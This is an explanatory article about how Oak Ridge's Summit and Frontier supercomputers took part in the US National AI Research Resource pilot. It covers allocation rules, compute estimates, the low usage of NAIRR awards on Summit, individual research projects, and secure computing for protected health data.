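# Oak Ridge supercomputers in the National AI Research Resource pilot

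## The pilot and how Oak Ridge came to take part

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot is a trial program in which the US government gives researchers and teachers access to computers, datasets, software and trained models for work on artificial intelligence. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research across most fields, launched it on 24 January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. One of the agencies was the Department of Energy (DOE), whose national laboratories run some of the largest computers in the world. Its contribution included time on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that had been due for retirement at the end of 2023.

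### Computing power and AI research

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters little by little as it works through examples. This consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers in bulk. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images, do this well because they carry out thousands of these operations at once.

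Supercomputer speed is usually measured in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A teraflop machine does a trillion a second, a petaflop machine a thousand trillion, and an exaflop machine a quintillion. A FLOPS figure is hard to interpret without knowing the precision, which is how many binary digits the computer keeps for each number. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) gives two speeds for Frontier, Summit's successor at Oak Ridge. Frontier reached 1.353 exaflops on the standard test, which uses the high precision most scientific simulations need, and 11.39 exaflops on a version that allows lower precision. AI training tolerates low precision. Comparing one machine's high-precision figure with another's lower-precision figure can therefore be misleading by a factor of about eight.

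A supercomputer is made up of many servers, called nodes, connected by a fast network. Each node has its own processors and memory, and usually several GPUs. Oak Ridge grants time in node-hours, where one node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. A project that runs on 100 nodes for ten hours uses 1,000 node-hours, even if some of the GPUs are idle.

How much computing power an AI researcher needs depends on the work. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024), the report of an NSF workshop, ranks training a large model from scratch as the most demanding work and querying a finished model as the least. Even less demanding work can require enough GPUs to hold a large model in memory, and researchers repeat nearly every experiment many times as they adjust settings and look for errors. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing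 the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) cites published estimates of about $50,000 to train a model with 110 million parameters and $1.6 million to train one with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

A professor's grant typically buys a few GPUs for one laboratory, and graduate students keep them running. A campus cluster, if the university has one, may have a few hundred GPUs that many departments share. Some companies have tens of thousands, according to Gil and Jha, and academics who want to use them must usually work with the company, sometimes on research they cannot publish. This gap is called the compute divide. People in Washington who support spending public money to close it argue that the divide draws talent out of universities and narrows the questions that anyone outside industry can ask.

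### From the 2020 Act to the launch

Congress took the matter up in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The section now in the US Code as *National AI Research Resource Task Force* (2020) required NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to appoint twelve experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations, to study whether a national resource was feasible and draw up a plan for it. The Act did not create the resource itself. It defined the resource broadly, as computing for researchers and students in all fields, close to datasets that are ready for AI use, with teaching tools and user support. The task force started work in June 2021. One member, Frederick Streitz, came from a DOE laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, and none came from Oak Ridge.

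The NAIRR Task Force published its final report in January 2023. It proposed a federation rather than one new national computing centre. Several agencies would pay for machines and data at many sites, and an independent, non-governmental body would run a single portal to all of them. A majority of the task force's members wanted NSF as the administrative home. The federation would have an open zone for ordinary research and a secure one for legally protected data, such as health records. Academic researchers would have priority, and most users would pay nothing.

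The task force recommended that the resource initially offer 48 to 60 million hours on nodes with four GPUs each, enough to give 50,000 people about 1,000 hours apiece, and triple that amount by around the end of the second year. It also recommended including at least one machine able to train a trillion-parameter model.

The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, though the yearly figures in its budget add up to $2.65 billion. Of this, $2.25 billion would go to computers, data and other resources, $370 million to the operating body and $30 million to outside evaluation. To reach the total, the task force took one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021, adjusted it because demand had exceeded supply, and arrived at about $53 million per 1,000 users. It then added other services and assumed that the number of AI researchers would keep growing and that the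 average user would need about as much computing as a typical user of existing academic supercomputers. The $2.6 billion is therefore an estimate of the cost of serving more people at roughly the existing level, not of matching the companies.

The report also included, in a separate box, a smaller idea that became the pilot. While the full resource was being built, the government could give researchers time on machines it already had, with some extra money to cover the added use, and phase out the arrangement once the full resource opened. The task force had imagined this stopgap running alongside a construction programme funded by Congress, but no such programme existed when the pilot began. Katie Antypas, then director of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, noted in her April 2024 slides, *Broadening Access to AI Resources*, that Congress had not yet appropriated any funding for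 the NAIRR (Antypas, 2024).

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The order gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot consistent with the task force's recommendations, and gave the agencies NSF chose as partners 45 days to report which resources they could offer (Federal Register, 2023). NSF launched the pilot four days before its deadline. Because a president cannot appropriate money by executive order, NSF had to assemble the pilot largely from what agencies already owned and what companies were willing to give.

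Because the pilot originated in an executive order, a later administration could easily undo it. In January 2025 the incoming administration ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Order 14110, with instructions to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy (Federal Register, 2025). The pilot survived, and later that year FYI, the science policy news service of the American Institute of Physics, reported that the administration's AI plan called for "lean and sustainable NAIRR operations" and that NSF was promising a "next phase".

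### What the pilot was for, and who did what

NSF planned the pilot to last two years. Antypas listed three goals: to demonstrate the value of the NAIRR concept, to support new kinds of AI research while reaching a broad range of people, and to learn how to design the full version. The first goal was partly political. In its launch announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024), NSF called the pilot a proof of concept "to ignite the level of investment needed" for the whole project. So when NSF or its partners described the pilot's successes, they were also making a case for a larger budget.

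The pilot gave first priority to research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, in keeping with the title of the executive order. Uses of AI in health care, the environment and infrastructure came next. Applicants had to belong to a US institution: a university or college, a nonprofit, a federal, state, local or tribal agency, a federally funded research centre, or a small company with a federal grant. The pilot provided only infrastructure, so successful applicants needed other funding for salaries and research costs.

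NSF ran the programme office and the web portal, and divided operations into four parts. NAIRR Open handled general access to computers and other resources. NAIRR Secure, which the Department of Energy (DOE) led jointly with the National Institutes of Health, was for research on sensitive data. NAIRR Software worked on making tools run across different machines, and NAIRR Classroom supported teaching. Several agencies mainly contributed data, such as the Department of Agriculture's Census of Agriculture. Companies provided cloud credits, software, and access to models whose inner workings they keep private. DOE contributed computing resources at Oak Ridge and at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, where researchers could try out specialised AI chips from four manufacturers.

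Oak Ridge also supplied two of the nine members of the working group that oversaw applications: Bronson Messer and Veronica Vergara.

### How DOE normally grants time

Summit and Frontier belong to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF). DOE's Office of Science funds the facility, and outside scientists can apply to use it. In 2024, OLCF had 2,072 users on 639 projects. Summit opened in 2018 with a peak speed of about 200 petaflops and 4,608 nodes, each with IBM processors and six Nvidia V100 GPUs. Frontier, its successor, was the first supercomputer to pass a quintillion calculations a second.

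DOE divides the time on such machines three ways. About 60% goes to INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), a yearly competition for very large projects on major problems in science and engineering. In 2024 INCITE accounted for 38.8 million node-hours on Frontier. Another 30% goes to the ASCR (Advanced Scientific Computing Research) Leadership Computing Challenge, named after the DOE programme. It also has a yearly call, open to national laboratories, universities and industry, but gives more weight to the department's own priorities. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's guide for new users, the challenge favours risky simulations with a high potential payoff in areas such as energy and climate, work on national emergencies, and projects that bring in people new to machines of this size.

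The last 10% is the director's discretionary reserve. Scientists can apply at any time of year, and an internal council and independent referees judge the requests. Much of it is for teams preparing their programs for the two big competitions, though OLCF also uses it for unconventional research topics and partnerships that matter to DOE or the laboratory. The average award on Frontier in 2024 was about 28,800 node-hours.

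University researchers could therefore use Oak Ridge long before the pilot, and widening the community of users is a stated purpose of two of the three routes. The ordinary system differs from a programme like the NAIRR in the kind of work it is designed to reward. OLCF counts a run as a "capability job" if it uses at least a fifth of the machine at once. DOE's 2024 target was for such jobs to use 35% of the node-hours on Frontier; they used 57.55%, and Abraham and colleagues write that the facility "aggressively prioritizes" them in the queue. A fifth of Summit is more than 5,500 GPUs. The AI researchers at the NSF workshop said that many of them would need 100 GPUs or more, but that everyone needed four to eight, which is one or two Summit nodes.

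Timing is a second difficulty. AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, with frequent deadlines, and their experiments are often so exploratory that they cannot say in advance how much computing they will use. As Gil and Jha point out, that puts them at a disadvantage when they have to write a competitive proposal describing the work and its expected results, and jobs in a shared queue may not finish before the deadline. The workshop's participants wanted reviewers to approve research themes rather than detailed plans. After OLCF approves a project, the laboratory's export-control staff review it, its leader registers in a personnel system (which can take 15 days or more), and the leader's university must have a signed agreement with the contractor that runs the laboratory. The NAIRR Task Force, by contrast, suggested a starter award of about $1,000 worth of computing, with a simple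 form and an answer in under two weeks.

The task force saw that these two systems would conflict, and it favored the older one. It recommended that the NAIRR send researchers who wanted to use government-owned machines through the existing approval process. The Department of Energy (DOE) did this with Frontier. In its May 2024 announcement, *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*, DOE invited researchers who wanted time on its newest machines to enter the same INCITE competition as other applicants.

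Summit could be treated differently because of an accident of timing. OLCF had expected to switch it off at the end of 2023, so it had offered no time on it for 2024 through either of the big competitions. At the launch, the Department of Energy said it was extending Summit's life to support NAIRR Secure, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because OLCF's sponsors had already agreed to SummitPLUS, a programme for the extra year, in September 2023. Its call for proposals closed on 30 October, the day the president signed the order. Officials may well have had the NAIRR in mind by then, since the task force's report had been public for months. Still, by the time agencies had to tell NSF what they could spare, Oak Ridge already had a 200-petaflop machine with another year to run and no INCITE projects waiting for it.

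## Summit's time: what was offered and how much it was worth

### The extra year and SummitPLUS

At the start of 2024 Summit was more than five years old, but only three machines in the United States were faster. To keep it running for another year, OLCF had to buy a new file system, Alpine2, because the old one, Alpine, had reached the end of its life. The network equipment that had linked Summit to Alpine was no longer on sale, so OLCF had to buy the next generation, which at first did not work well with the old equipment. Abraham and colleagues attribute a couple of long unplanned outages to this mismatch and to software bugs it triggered. Even so, users could reach Summit 98.5% of the time between 24 January 2024, the day NSF launched the pilot, and 15 November.

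The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) gave out most of that time through SummitPLUS. The programme was open to universities, companies and government agencies in any field, provided their code was ready to run at large scale. OLCF received 169 proposals and accepted 108. Awards averaged 175,000 node-hours, ranged from 20,000 to 300,000, and totalled 19.04 million. OLCF deliberately promised more time than it had set aside, to keep the machine busy, and SummitPLUS teams used 21.4 million node-hours. Projects could exceed their awards, and one gas-turbine project at GE Vernova used 2.65 million node-hours on an award of 247,400. OLCF counted 26 of the 108 awards as AI or data-intensive work.

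None of this was NAIRR time. SummitPLUS applications closed almost three months before the pilot began, and applicants did not have to work on AI. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility planned to give SummitPLUS only part of Summit. Its web page for applicants, *Summit begins a new era*, describes SummitPLUS as one of several new programmes for 2024, taking "a significant portion" of the machine. Summit had 32.4 million node-hours available that year. All its users, including staff, consumed 23.7 million, and the other 8.6 million went unused.

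### What NAIRR applicants had to do

The pilot's first call for requests ran from the launch until 1 March 2024. NSF's *All About The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Effort* (2024) lists Summit among the machines on offer, alongside Argonne's collection of experimental AI chips and NSF-funded systems in Texas, Illinois and Pittsburgh. NSF expected to support 25 to 50 projects at this stage.

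Applying to the NAIRR Pilot was fairly easy. The instructions asked for a description of at most three pages, with an estimate of the computing needed, a preferred machine and an alternative. Projects were supposed to finish within six months, and their results had to be open and publishable. Because some machines were at federal sites, applicants also had to list the citizenship of every team member who would need an account. Reviewers considered whether the team was ready to start, whether it had experience with large computers, and how well the project fitted the theme of trustworthy AI.

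Applicants for Summit also had to propose work "at a scale that require at least 20% of the Summit system". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, quotes this condition from the pilot's website. That share is about 922 nodes, the same threshold that OLCF sets for a capability job, and far more than AI researchers had said they needed at the NSF workshop.

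The pilot also asked newcomers to work at a scale that OLCF's own users did not usually reach that year. Jobs using at least a fifth of the machine accounted for 36.94% of all node-hours on Summit in 2024, down from 56.51% in 2023, and for only 32.37% of those in SummitPLUS. DOE had set a target of 35% for 2023 but set none for 2024, Summit's extra year.

This call did not include Frontier. On 6 May 2024, the Department of Energy invited teams to compete for time on Frontier through INCITE, with proposals due by 14 June. INCITE awards follow the calendar year, so a successful team would have waited until January 2025 to begin.

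### How much of Summit the pilot received

According to Antypas, NSF received more than 150 requests in the first call. It accepted 35, fewer than one in four, whereas OLCF had accepted nearly two-thirds of SummitPLUS proposals. Eight of the 35 went to DOE systems. In *Argonne to support new AI for science projects*, Argonne National Laboratory puts its share at three, which suggests that Oak Ridge took the other five.

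Neither NSF nor OLCF appears to have published the total node-hours those projects received. Abraham and colleagues list each Summit project's award and use in an appendix, but do not mark which projects belonged to the pilot. Two can be identified with confidence. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researcher to Advance AI Using Powerful Federal Computing Resources* announces a NAIRR award of 100,000 node-hours on Summit to Abhinav Shrivastava, and Virginia Tech (2024) reports a NAIRR award on Summit to Anuj Karpatne, whose project has 750,000 node-hours in the OLCF list. Five other machine-learning projects probably came through the pilot too, since they have neighbouring project numbers, later than those of the SummitPLUS projects, and leaders outside Oak Ridge.

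| Lead institution | Node-hours awarded | Node-hours used |
|---|---:|---:|
| Virginia Tech | 750,000 | 0 |
| University Corporation for Atmospheric Research | 500,000 | 0 |
| Johns Hopkins University | 175,000 | 2 |
| University of Maryland | 100,000 | 2,100 |
| Vanderbilt University | 100,000 | 1,925 |
| University of California, San Francisco | 17,250 | 906 |
| University of Toledo | 500 | 0 |
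| Total | 1,642,750 | 4,933 |

This list of seven NAIRR projects is an inference. The first-round count suggests five, so some of the seven may be later awards or not NAIRR awards at all. But the result does not depend much on which projects are counted. The two confirmed projects used 2,100 of their combined 850,000 node-hours. All seven together used 0.3% of their time, about what all of Summit delivers in 64 minutes.

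Abraham and colleagues give no reason for this. The zero for Virginia Tech is especially puzzling, because the university wrote in June 2024 that Karpatne was using Summit. The team may have done its computing under another project or on another machine. A shortage of capacity can be ruled out, because Summit's unused node-hours that year were five times the total promised to the seven projects.

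The smaller awards also make it doubtful that anyone enforced the 20% rule strictly. A job running on 20% of Summit's nodes would have used up Toledo's 500 node-hours in 33 minutes and San Francisco's 17,250 in less than a day.

### Peak capacity and time granted

Most descriptions of the pilot's size start from its hardware. CSET made the most careful hardware-based estimate in 2024 and revised it that August to include the time projects had been given.

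It added up the peak speeds of the six computing resources in the initial pool, after converting them to half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits. The conversion raises Summit's peak about 16-fold, from the usual figure of 200 petaflops at high precision to about 3.3 exaflops, because each V100 has tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of half-precision numbers very quickly. The whole pool came to 3.77 exaflops, of which Summit accounted for 87.5% and the next largest system, Frontera in Texas, for 4.5%.

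CSET equates the pool with about 5,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that AI companies were buying in bulk at the time. The conversion implies about 750 teraflops per chip, which matches the slower of the two main versions of the H100. The pool would equal about 3,800 of the faster version, which is common in large training clusters. By CSET's conversion, a Summit node with its six V100s is roughly equal to one H100, so a Summit node-hour is roughly equal to one H100-hour, at least for arithmetic.

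CSET cites outside assessments that Meta and Microsoft had each bought more than 150,000 H100s, about 30 times the size of the pool, and that Google and Amazon had each bought 50,000. Meta had announced plans for more than 350,000 by the end of 2024.

Even this overstates the pilot's capacity, because it counts all of Summit as if NAIRR projects could use it full-time. To correct for that, CSET also multiplied the hours granted to each project by the speed of the machine, which gave a total of about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations for the whole pilot. The entire pool could do that much in less than ten days at peak speed, and Meta's 150,000 H100s could do it in about eight hours.

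The second figure is probably too low. CSET left out 750,000 hours that the pilot's project list didn't assign to a named machine, and Virginia Tech's award on Summit was also exactly 750,000 hours. If these are the same hours, they add 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations and bring the total to about 5.1 × 10²⁴. By the same calculation, the seven awards in the table come to 4.3 × 10²⁴, so Summit accounted for most of the time granted, as it did for most of the hardware. The low usage is therefore serious for the whole pilot and not only for Oak Ridge, because most of the computing the pilot had promised by mid-2024 may have been Summit time that hardly anyone used.

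CSET acknowledges that its estimate assumes every chip runs at full speed, ignores memory, and relies on outside guesses about how much computing companies used to train their models. CSET also warns that supercomputers often have unusual designs that make large AI programs harder to run. All of these limits except the guesses about companies tend to make the estimate overstate what a researcher could have done with the pool.

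### What an award could train

An average SummitPLUS award shows what the time was worth in practice. At half precision a Summit node performs at most about 0.72 petaflops, or 7.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. An award of 175,000 node-hours is 6.3 × 10⁸ node-seconds, so the most it could deliver is

6.3 × 10⁸ × 7.2 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.5 × 10²³ operations.

A team running on a fifth of the machine would use up the award in 190 hours, or about eight days.

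No real program reaches peak speed, because GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory or from one another. For training a large language model on V100s, 30% of peak would be a good result, and at that rate the award provides about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. The 73% utilisation that OLCF reports for Summit in 2024 is instead the share of node-hours in which a node was running a job, however efficiently.

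OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. At Summit's peak speed, the average award would have covered that run with plenty of time left over. At 30% of peak, it would have covered less than half of the run, and even the largest SummitPLUS award would have fallen short. Virginia Tech's 750,000 node-hours would have covered almost two runs at that lower speed.

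By 2024 the leading companies were far beyond GPT-3. CSET calculates that training GPT-4 would have taken 73 days on the whole of Summit at peak speed. At 30% of peak speed, it would have taken 243 days, which is most of Summit's final year, and nobody else could have used the machine during that time.

The same 1.4 × 10²³ operations would train a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens about three times. That is a serious project for a university group, and well beyond what a few GPUs in one laboratory could do in a reasonable time. The time on offer could have supported a lot of research on models of moderate size, though it would not have let academics match the companies.

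### The age of the V100

Language models need more than operations, and Summit compared worse on their other requirements. Nearly all of its nodes use V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, with 16 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 80 for an H100, so each of these nodes has 96 gigabytes split across six chips.

Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the parameter itself, the latest correction to it and a running record of past corrections. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 112 gigabytes before it has processed any text, which is more than the GPUs in a Summit node can hold but fits easily on two H100s. A model with 70 billion parameters needs at least 12 Summit nodes, or 14 H100s. Running a finished model takes about 2 bytes per parameter, so a 7-billion-parameter model barely fits on one V100, with little memory left for the text.

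Researchers can get around this by splitting a model across many GPUs, and Summit had a fast network for doing so. But splitting takes programming effort, and the GPUs lose time exchanging partial results. Because of its age, the V100 also lacks hardware support for bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that most developers of large models had adopted by 2024 because it handles very large and very small values better. Summit's IBM processors were another obstacle, since developers mostly package AI software for Intel and AMD processors. A student with a program working on a campus cluster could not expect it to run on Summit unchanged.

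A few weeks of such work would set back a project limited to six months. But the hardware cannot fully explain the low usage. Abraham and colleagues also list a University of Montreal team that used 1.09 million node-hours on Summit in 2024, about 220 times as much as the seven probable NAIRR projects combined. The team was building large models that handle several kinds of data and already had experience with Oak Ridge's machines. Because it is Canadian, it must have gained access outside NAIRR. People who knew Summit could evidently still do large-scale AI work on it.

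### The shutdown and the catalogue since

OLCF had planned to run Summit until October 2024 but extended its operation to 15 November. Over six years, Summit delivered more than 200 million node-hours. It shut down six months and nine days after the first NAIRR projects were announced on 6 May. A team that spent a month getting accounts and adapting its software could not make up that time later.

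By 18 July 2024, NSF no longer listed Summit among the agency-funded machines that researchers could request. Slides from that date, *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Overview* (Antypas and Suarez, 2024), list Argonne's AI chips and a longer set of university systems. Summit seems to have been open to new requests for little more than the five weeks of the first call.

As of January 2026, no Oak Ridge system had replaced Summit in the pilot's general catalogue. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists Argonne's testbed as the only DOE system. OLCF appears on a separate page of other places to try, with a link to its ordinary application process. Frontier's work on protected data ran under separate arrangements.

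The newer university machines in the catalogue are much smaller than Summit but easier to use for AI. Five of them have a total of 1,360 H100s or closely related Grace Hopper chips, while Summit had the equivalent of just under 4,400 H100s by CSET's conversion. The pilot also still offers 472 V100s, at Pittsburgh and San Diego, so Summit's chips still had some use when OLCF switched it off.

Several of Oak Ridge's own teams have also received computing time through the pilot to train scientific models, some of it on computers that Nvidia provided, according to the laboratory's *AI Initiative projects receive NAIRR, INCITE awards for foundation models*.

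## What the Oak Ridge machines were used for

### The first awards

NSF and the Department of Energy announced the pilot's first 35 projects at a White House event on 6 May 2024. They placed 27 on NSF-funded systems in Illinois, Texas and Pittsburgh, and the other eight on Summit and Argonne's AI Testbed. NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said at the event that 50 projects had received positive reviews but the pilot lacked the resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. Much of Summit's time went unused, so the pilot was probably short of machines that applicants could readily use.

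The Department of Energy described the 35 projects as a group, with themes that included the safety of language models, privacy, and mapping permafrost damage from satellite images. It did not say which machines were used for most of these themes, so its description does not show what ran at Oak Ridge. Only two of the subjects it mentioned, a model of lakes and the protection of medical images, clearly match projects in OLCF's list for Summit.

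Argonne's three are better documented. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility names Wenqian Dong of Florida International University, who was building AI models to replace the slowest parts of scientific simulations, and Lijing Wang of the University of Connecticut, who was simulating how water moves on 2,000 mountain slopes. The third, Argonne scientist Ravi Madduri, worked on federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without sharing their data.

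By subtraction, five of the projects were on Summit, and university announcements identify most of them. Vanderbilt University and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) each reported a first-round award whose subject matches a project in OLCF's Summit list. Virginia Tech's award was also in the first round, and Maryland's probably was too. The fifth could be any of the three other likely NAIRR projects on Summit: a weather and climate model at the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, a study of reasoning in language models at Johns Hopkins, or an AI career-assessment tool for university faculty at Toledo.

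### Lakes, scans and doctors' notes

Anuj Karpatne of Virginia Tech wanted to build Lake-GPT, a foundation model for lakes. A foundation model is a large model that researchers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Lake-GPT would forecast water quality in lakes and reservoirs across the United States and let ecologists explore how changes in climate and water use might affect it.

Virginia Tech describes the method as knowledge-guided machine learning. Karpatne's approach combines measurements with established science, such as the conservation of mass and energy. An ordinary neural network learns only from measurements, so it can predict something physically impossible, such as a lake that gains heat without a source. One common way to build in the science is to add a penalty during training whenever a prediction breaks a physical law. The approach should help most where measurements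 are sparse.

The size of the award is uncertain. OLCF lists 750,000 node-hours, but the University of Minnesota's *CS&E Alum Anuj Karpatne Featured at White House Event for AI Research* gives 750,000 GPU-hours, which would be 125,000 node-hours at six GPUs per Summit node. Minnesota may well be right, because 750,000 node-hours would be two and a half times the largest SummitPLUS award. If so, the seven probable NAIRR projects were promised about 1.02 million node-hours rather than 1.64 million, and used 0.5% of that time rather than 0.3%.

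The Lake-GPT team's research went ahead. *LakeFM* (Neog, Fatemi et al., 2026) presents a foundation model for lakes that works with irregular measurements of many variables at several depths. KDD, a leading data-mining conference, accepted the paper for 2026, and seven of the eight Lake-GPT team members are among its authors. They probably trained the model on other machines, since OLCF recorded no use of Summit by Lake-GPT.

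Yuankai Huo's team at Vanderbilt wanted to stop people from training AI on hospital scans without permission. Vanderbilt University's *Novel approach to safeguard patient data included among NSF-led National AI Research* (2024) describes a plan to add invisible noise to more than 2 million MRI and CT images. The noise does not affect a doctor's reading, but it gives a neural network an easy shortcut during training. The network learns the shortcut instead of the anatomy and then performs badly on ordinary scans. Researchers call such images "unlearnable examples". The team wanted noise that would work however the images were later labelled, since a hospital cannot predict what someone will train a model to do.

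At UCSF, Madhumita Sushil proposed to train a language model on the hospital's de-identified clinical notes and on measurements taken over time. UCSF (2024) lists the project as one of two first-round awards to the university. Sushil chose a design called Mamba, which suits patients with long histories. Most language models compare each fragment of text with every earlier one, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba keeps a running summary that it updates with each new fragment, so computation grows only in proportion to the length.

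Abhinav Shrivastava's project at Maryland was on representation learning, which means training networks to turn raw data into numerical descriptions that are useful for many tasks.

Vanderbilt, UCSF and Maryland used very little computing time for a supercomputer, though not for a university laboratory. Vanderbilt's 1,925 node-hours equal 11,550 GPU-hours, about what one server with eight GPUs delivers in 60 days. Maryland used slightly more and UCSF about half as much. That could support some useful experiments, but a laboratory with one good server could have done as much computing without learning to use Summit. Summit's shutdown in November also left the teams little time to do more.

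### Protected data and CITADEL

Abraham and colleagues list Sushil's project, unlike the others, under Summit's enclave for protected data. They list three discretionary projects there for 2024, and the other two used no time. Names and addresses are easy to remove from a table, but a doctor may mention a patient's relatives, employer or home town anywhere in a note, and software cannot reliably find every such detail.

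NAIRR Secure was the part of the pilot concerned with data of this kind. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, the leaders of NAIRR Secure planned to assemble examples of secure computing systems and privacy tools, look for safe ways to combine datasets, and work out how software could run in both the secure and open parts of the resource. They would then write requirements for a permanent version. NAIRR Secure was therefore more a design exercise than a service open to any researcher, though Oak Ridge contributed a system that already worked.

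That system, CITADEL, predates the pilot. Edmon Begoli of Oak Ridge built the prototype for the Million Veteran Program, a Department of Veterans Affairs study of genes and health, and colleagues extended it to other kinds of protected data. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reports that security professionals tested it by simulating attacks and that an outside body accredited it. Outside the pilot, a cancer project that Oak Ridge runs with the National Cancer Institute developed a language model on Summit under CITADEL and used the model to process 2.7 million pathology reports from six cancer registries.

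The procedure now applies to Frontier, and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) describes it in detail in *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*. A research team first applies for a project through OLCF's ordinary approval process. An approved project exists only on the protected side. Each member then applies for an account that works only for that project, so someone on three protected projects has three usernames and three home directories. Members log in with two-factor authentication, normally from internet addresses that OLCF has approved in advance.

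Data enter through Globus, a file-transfer service, using dedicated servers that users cannot log in to. The files are stored on Arx, which only the protected side can access. The login computers have the same software as Frontier's ordinary ones but no internet connection. The lack of internet access complicates AI work because many programs download code or models as they run. If a team cannot remove that dependence, OLCF may set up a partner project on the open side, where the team builds its software. The protected side has read-only access to that software.

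Researchers submit their jobs to a special queue. Before each job begins, Frontier restarts the assigned nodes with a version of the operating system that connects only to Arx. It restarts them again before assigning them to anyone else. The restarts cause a slight delay, but they let researchers use the same processors as everyone else, so OLCF does not need to buy a second supercomputer for protected work.

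Teams also export their results through Globus. The rules for each team's data determine what it may export, and exports are the hardest part to secure by technical means. Separate accounts and restarted nodes keep outsiders away from patient records, but they provide no way to tell whether an exported table of results, or a model trained on the records, would reveal something about a patient.

### Synthetic COVID records

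The National Institutes of Health and Oak Ridge worked on a related problem with the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), a large collection of patient records from many US institutions. They wanted to know whether software could produce artificial records realistic enough for research and safe enough to share more widely than the originals.

The project was part of both the NAIRR pilot and a trial of the National Secure Data Service, a planned federal service for research on confidential data. America's DataHub Consortium, a public-private partnership that supports the work of NSF's statistics centre, set out the brief in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large, Real-World Data* (2024). The consortium reports that it awarded the research company Westat a $992,873 contract for the two years from September 2024, with Tumult Labs as Westat's partner.

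To make synthetic data, researchers fit a statistical or machine-learning model to real records and use it to generate new ones. If older patients in the real data have more hospital visits, older patients in the synthetic data should too, but no invented patient is supposed to correspond to a real person. This makes tiered access possible. Many researchers could explore the synthetic version and write their programs on it while the real records stayed restricted. The brief also called for verification metrics. With these, a researcher who found a pattern in the synthetic data could request a measure of how closely it agreed with the real data, without seeing the real estimate.

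Synthetic records can still identify real patients, because a model that fits its training data too closely can reproduce a real patient's record with only small changes. The risk is greatest for people with rare diseases or unusual histories. Smoothing out unusual cases protects these people but also removes what a rare-disease specialist would want to study. The consortium therefore required tests of both accuracy and disclosure risk, and wanted the re-identification risk settled before anyone used the data for research.

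A supercomputer suited the project because the brief anticipated datasets of more than 30 billion rows, which analysts usually divide into blocks and process separately. N3C's own secure system could process slices of the data one after another, but it was short of memory and could run little in parallel. The team also chose a demanding method. It adapted CEHR-GPT, a program that predicts the events in a patient's history one at a time, much as a language model predicts text. The team found this better suited to linked medical tables than generative adversarial networks, an older technique in which one network invents records and another tries to detect them.

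Legal agreements then took up much of the time. According to a list of lessons from the project by America's DataHub Consortium, the team could not quickly agree on terms for using the real records at Oak Ridge, so it started with synthetic data under a narrower agreement. When N3C later temporarily suspended access to its own system, the team continued development at Oak Ridge with a comparable public dataset. None of the data the team describes using there needed a secure environment.

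The consortium reports that the team deployed and tested code, and it offers much practical advice that would be useful to anyone designing a permanent NAIRR Secure. Small agreements for specific parts of the work proved more feasible than one comprehensive agreement, and the team relied heavily on OLCF's office hours. But the consortium does not report that real N3C records reached Oak Ridge or that the team produced a synthetic version of them there. It also does not answer the central question of whether a generator trained on the full collection could be both accurate and private.

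### A notebook service and a question-answering system

OLCF did two smaller pieces of work for NAIRR Secure. One was a service for Jupyter notebooks, web pages in which a researcher writes a few lines of code, runs them and sees the result below. Many students learn to program this way, whereas supercomputer users normally type commands and submit jobs to a queue. OLCF wanted to connect the notebooks directly to Frontier, first for ordinary research and then for protected data. In April 2025 Abraham and colleagues still described this as work in progress.

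The other was a question-answering system, which OLCF developed with the National Institutes of Health. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question, so the model can base its answer on them. The team ran the system on Frontier and demonstrated it live in November 2024 at SC24, the main US supercomputing conference. Abraham and colleagues give no figures for its accuracy or number of users, so the demonstration is evidence that such a system could run on Frontier, but not that it helped researchers.

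### Oak Ridge scientists as recipients

Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists five NAIRR allocations to four teams of its own scientists in 2025, all for foundation models in science. Xiao Wang and Dan Lu's team received two, one for ORBIT, a model for predicting the behaviour of the Earth system, and one for an image-analysis model that the team planned to test by having it outline areas of cancer in pathology images. Dalton Lunga's team received time on Nvidia's resources to train models that combine satellite images with measurements on the ground.

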